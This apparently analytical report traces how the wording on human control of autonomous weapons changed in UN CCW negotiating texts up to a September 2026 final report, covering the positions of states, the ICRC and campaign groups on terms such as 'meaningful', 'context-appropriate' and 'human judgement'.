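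The studies are only a moderately good explanation of how the words entered the negotiating texts. The Pentagon's 2020 principles for military AI include "traceable" and "reliable", and NATO's 2021 principles include explainability, traceability and reliability, so delegates from NATO countries would have known these words from their own ministries. This also shows that the terms were not too obscure for governments to use. But a ministry can later revise a principle it adopts for its own programmes, which would be harder to do with the treaty that the Geneva text might become.

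Research could also have helped the objectors. According to the summary by Spazian and colleagues, UNIDIR had found that predictability and understandability are not "static or universally measurable qualities", since both depend on the user and the surroundings. UNIDIR saw this as a reason for care, but a government that disliked the provision could treat it as a reason to leave the provision out.

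### Where "context-appropriate human judgement and control" came from

The wording for the human role changed in almost every important document.

| Text | Wording |
|---|---|
| Guiding principles, 2019 | Human–machine interaction |
| Report, 2023 | Control |
| Rolling text, July 2024 | Context-appropriate human involvement and judgement |
| Rolling text, late 2024 | Context-appropriate human control and judgement |
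| Rolling text, December 2025 | Context-appropriate human judgement and control |
| Draft report, July 2026 | Human judgement and control |
| Final report, September 2026 | Control and human judgement |

The term "context-appropriate" most likely came from the UK government, which in 2022 called weapons unacceptable if they select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". The July 2024 text uses the same words with "and judgement" added. According to a UN transcript, when the group later debated "control and judgment", one delegate said they would have preferred "context appropriate human involvement", as the United Kingdom had the day before. UNIDIR had written in 2020 that the human element is "distributed and context dependent", and iPRAW had argued similarly, but neither used the term "context-appropriate".

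The 2025 phrase combines "judgement", the American term, with "control", the campaigners' term. The two were rivals before the talks began. "Context-appropriate" replaced the campaigners' adjective, "meaningful", and kept from the American adjective, "appropriate", the idea that the level of judgement and control may vary.

A more important change was in how the text used the phrase. Digital Watch notes that the version of 8 November 2024 would have prohibited the use of weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement. In the December 2025 text, such control was only "needed" to ensure compliance with the law, and Human Rights Watch objected that the text no longer banned weapons that lacked it. The organization added that the particular term mattered less than the prohibition, whereas for campaigners in 2014 the term had been the main goal.

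In September 2026 the chair suggested changing the word order from "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". Israel's delegate welcomed this because the earlier wording, read as a single concept, might suggest that someone must keep control of the weapon while it operates. In his view, people can also exercise judgment through design, settings and planning. The United Kingdom supported the change because human control is only one of the controls that armed forces use.

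Pakistan objected that attaching "human" only to "judgment" was dangerous, because a reader might conclude that a machine could exercise control over itself. Norway was "very skeptical" of the change and gave several reasons for keeping the words "human control" together. One was that people must be able to apply their judgments to the weapon as well as make them. Greece preferred the older word order but accepted the new one because the next sentence made clear that human beings exercise the control.

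The main disagreement was over the next sentence. The chair suggested that people could exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the expected effects that the attack would be lawful. Ireland proposed instead that they must "retain the capacity to give effect" to their judgment throughout the weapon's operation.

A Harpy crew that studied its search area and honestly concluded that an attack would be lawful would satisfy the chair's wording. Ireland's wording would also require the crew to be able to respond if an ambulance parked beside the radar. Norway objected to the chair's wording on legal grounds, citing the duty in Additional Protocol I to take constant care and reassess as circumstances change. Pakistan distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is an ability to act that even a diligent commander may lack.

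Singapore replied that Ireland's wording seemed to require constant human control, which contradicts the idea of autonomy and is impossible in air defence, where a threat may be seconds away. Norway answered that it meant only that if the law requires a judgment at some point, people must be able to put the result into effect at that point. Israel rejected even the chair's version because, in its view, IHL does not require a human determination for each use.

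The same dispute over how far planning can replace control at the point of use had earlier divided Ekelhof from SIPRI and the ICRC. The ICRC's delegate restated the 2020 report's view that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects "in the circumstances of a specific attack", but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. The December text reflects this view by requiring that users can adequately anticipate and control effects. This is one of the better cases for the studies' influence, though Additional Protocol I already forbids attacks whose effects people cannot limit as the law requires.

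The final report uses the phrase "control and human judgement". Before the group adopted the report, Türkiye stated for the record that the phrase sets no legal standard beyond existing IHL and does not require constant direct control. According to Spazian and colleagues, the chair's 2020 summary had already mentioned the view that effective control need not mean "direct, manual control". The United States had argued this in an August 2018 paper.

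### What stayed out, and the recorded objections

The word "meaningful" never entered the operative wording of these texts. The United States thought it implied a fixed minimum, unlike "appropriate". By 2026 its omission was familiar enough that a side event at the final session, organised by PEACEMOMO and a German foundation, had "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

Russia objects to more than the adjective. It told the preparatory meeting for the review conference that human control is an important element in complying with the law, but that states should decide on its "specific forms and methods". It saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Under this view, a defence ministry can use a study of how to exercise control, but the study's findings should not be part of an international rule. In a March 2026 report carried by ThePrint, Reuters attributed a similar position to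 both Russia and the United States, that existing law is enough.

On 3 September, India's delegate found the general paragraphs on human control "in a good shape", but wanted more discussion of the list of control measures that followed and of the measures to reduce risk, partly to make them practicable. He also asked the group to choose modal verbs that would not prejudge the kind of instrument. The chair had already deleted a paragraph on manufacturing and acquiring unlawful weapons, because "shall" sounded like treaty language to some delegations and "should" might weaken states' existing duties.

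Participants also disagreed about the list of control measures. Israel said it agreed with South Korea and the United States that the measures were practical tools a state may use in some situations. Canada did not consider them existing or cumulative obligations. The ICRC insisted that all of them are necessary for any autonomous weapon, even if the details vary. It also argued for accepting the 2020 report's measures on the ground that none sets a threshold such as a maximum area, although the lack of thresholds was a weakness of the report.

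The chair's suggestions that week dropped a limit on the number of engagements a weapon may carry out by itself. He apparently thought "scale of operation" covered it. Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC asked for the limit to be restored. Norway called it a very practical way to keep results in line with a commander's intentions, since the weapon would have to stop once it reached the limit until someone authorised it again. The limit would also have settled a question Article 36 had raised earlier, about how many attacks a single launch may contain.

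The negotiating texts include only some of the CNAS components. They cover training, testing and a human assessment of the law, but not an "informed, conscious decision" by an operator. Israel objected to any required human determination, so it would probably have opposed such a provision. CNAS had never asked states to adopt the components.

Controls on the environment, one of the three kinds of control in the SIPRI–ICRC report, did not become a category either. The closest measure in the December text would limit a weapon to a "defined perimeter" and to "military objects" to reduce harm to civilians. The perimeter is similar to a rule in the mine protocol, which requires armed forces to mark, fence and monitor certain minefields, but the measure does not require anyone to keep civilians out. The United States argued in 2023 that banning these weapons near civilians could lead to more deaths,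 an objection that a stricter rule would have faced.

The phrase "military objects" is a vague version of the ICRC's proposal to restrict these weapons to objects that are military by nature. In its August 2026 paper, the ICRC objected that the July draft had removed this restriction altogether. It illustrated the danger with a bus that carries soldiers, then returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. The ICRC also asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the draft did not include. SIPRI's experts had disagreed over both points in 2024.

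Ethics was the last idea to drop out of the negotiating texts. Under the mandate in the group's 2022 report (United Nations, 2022), "relevant ethical perspectives" were to guide its work alongside the law. The December 2025 text still included a call for "due regard for ethical considerations" within the chain of command. Israel proposed deleting this phrase in September 2026 on the grounds that it mixed too many concepts, and Human Rights Watch reports that the final version has no such reference. The final version also omits earlier references to design and development, the first stages of the life cycle that delegates had set out in 2018.
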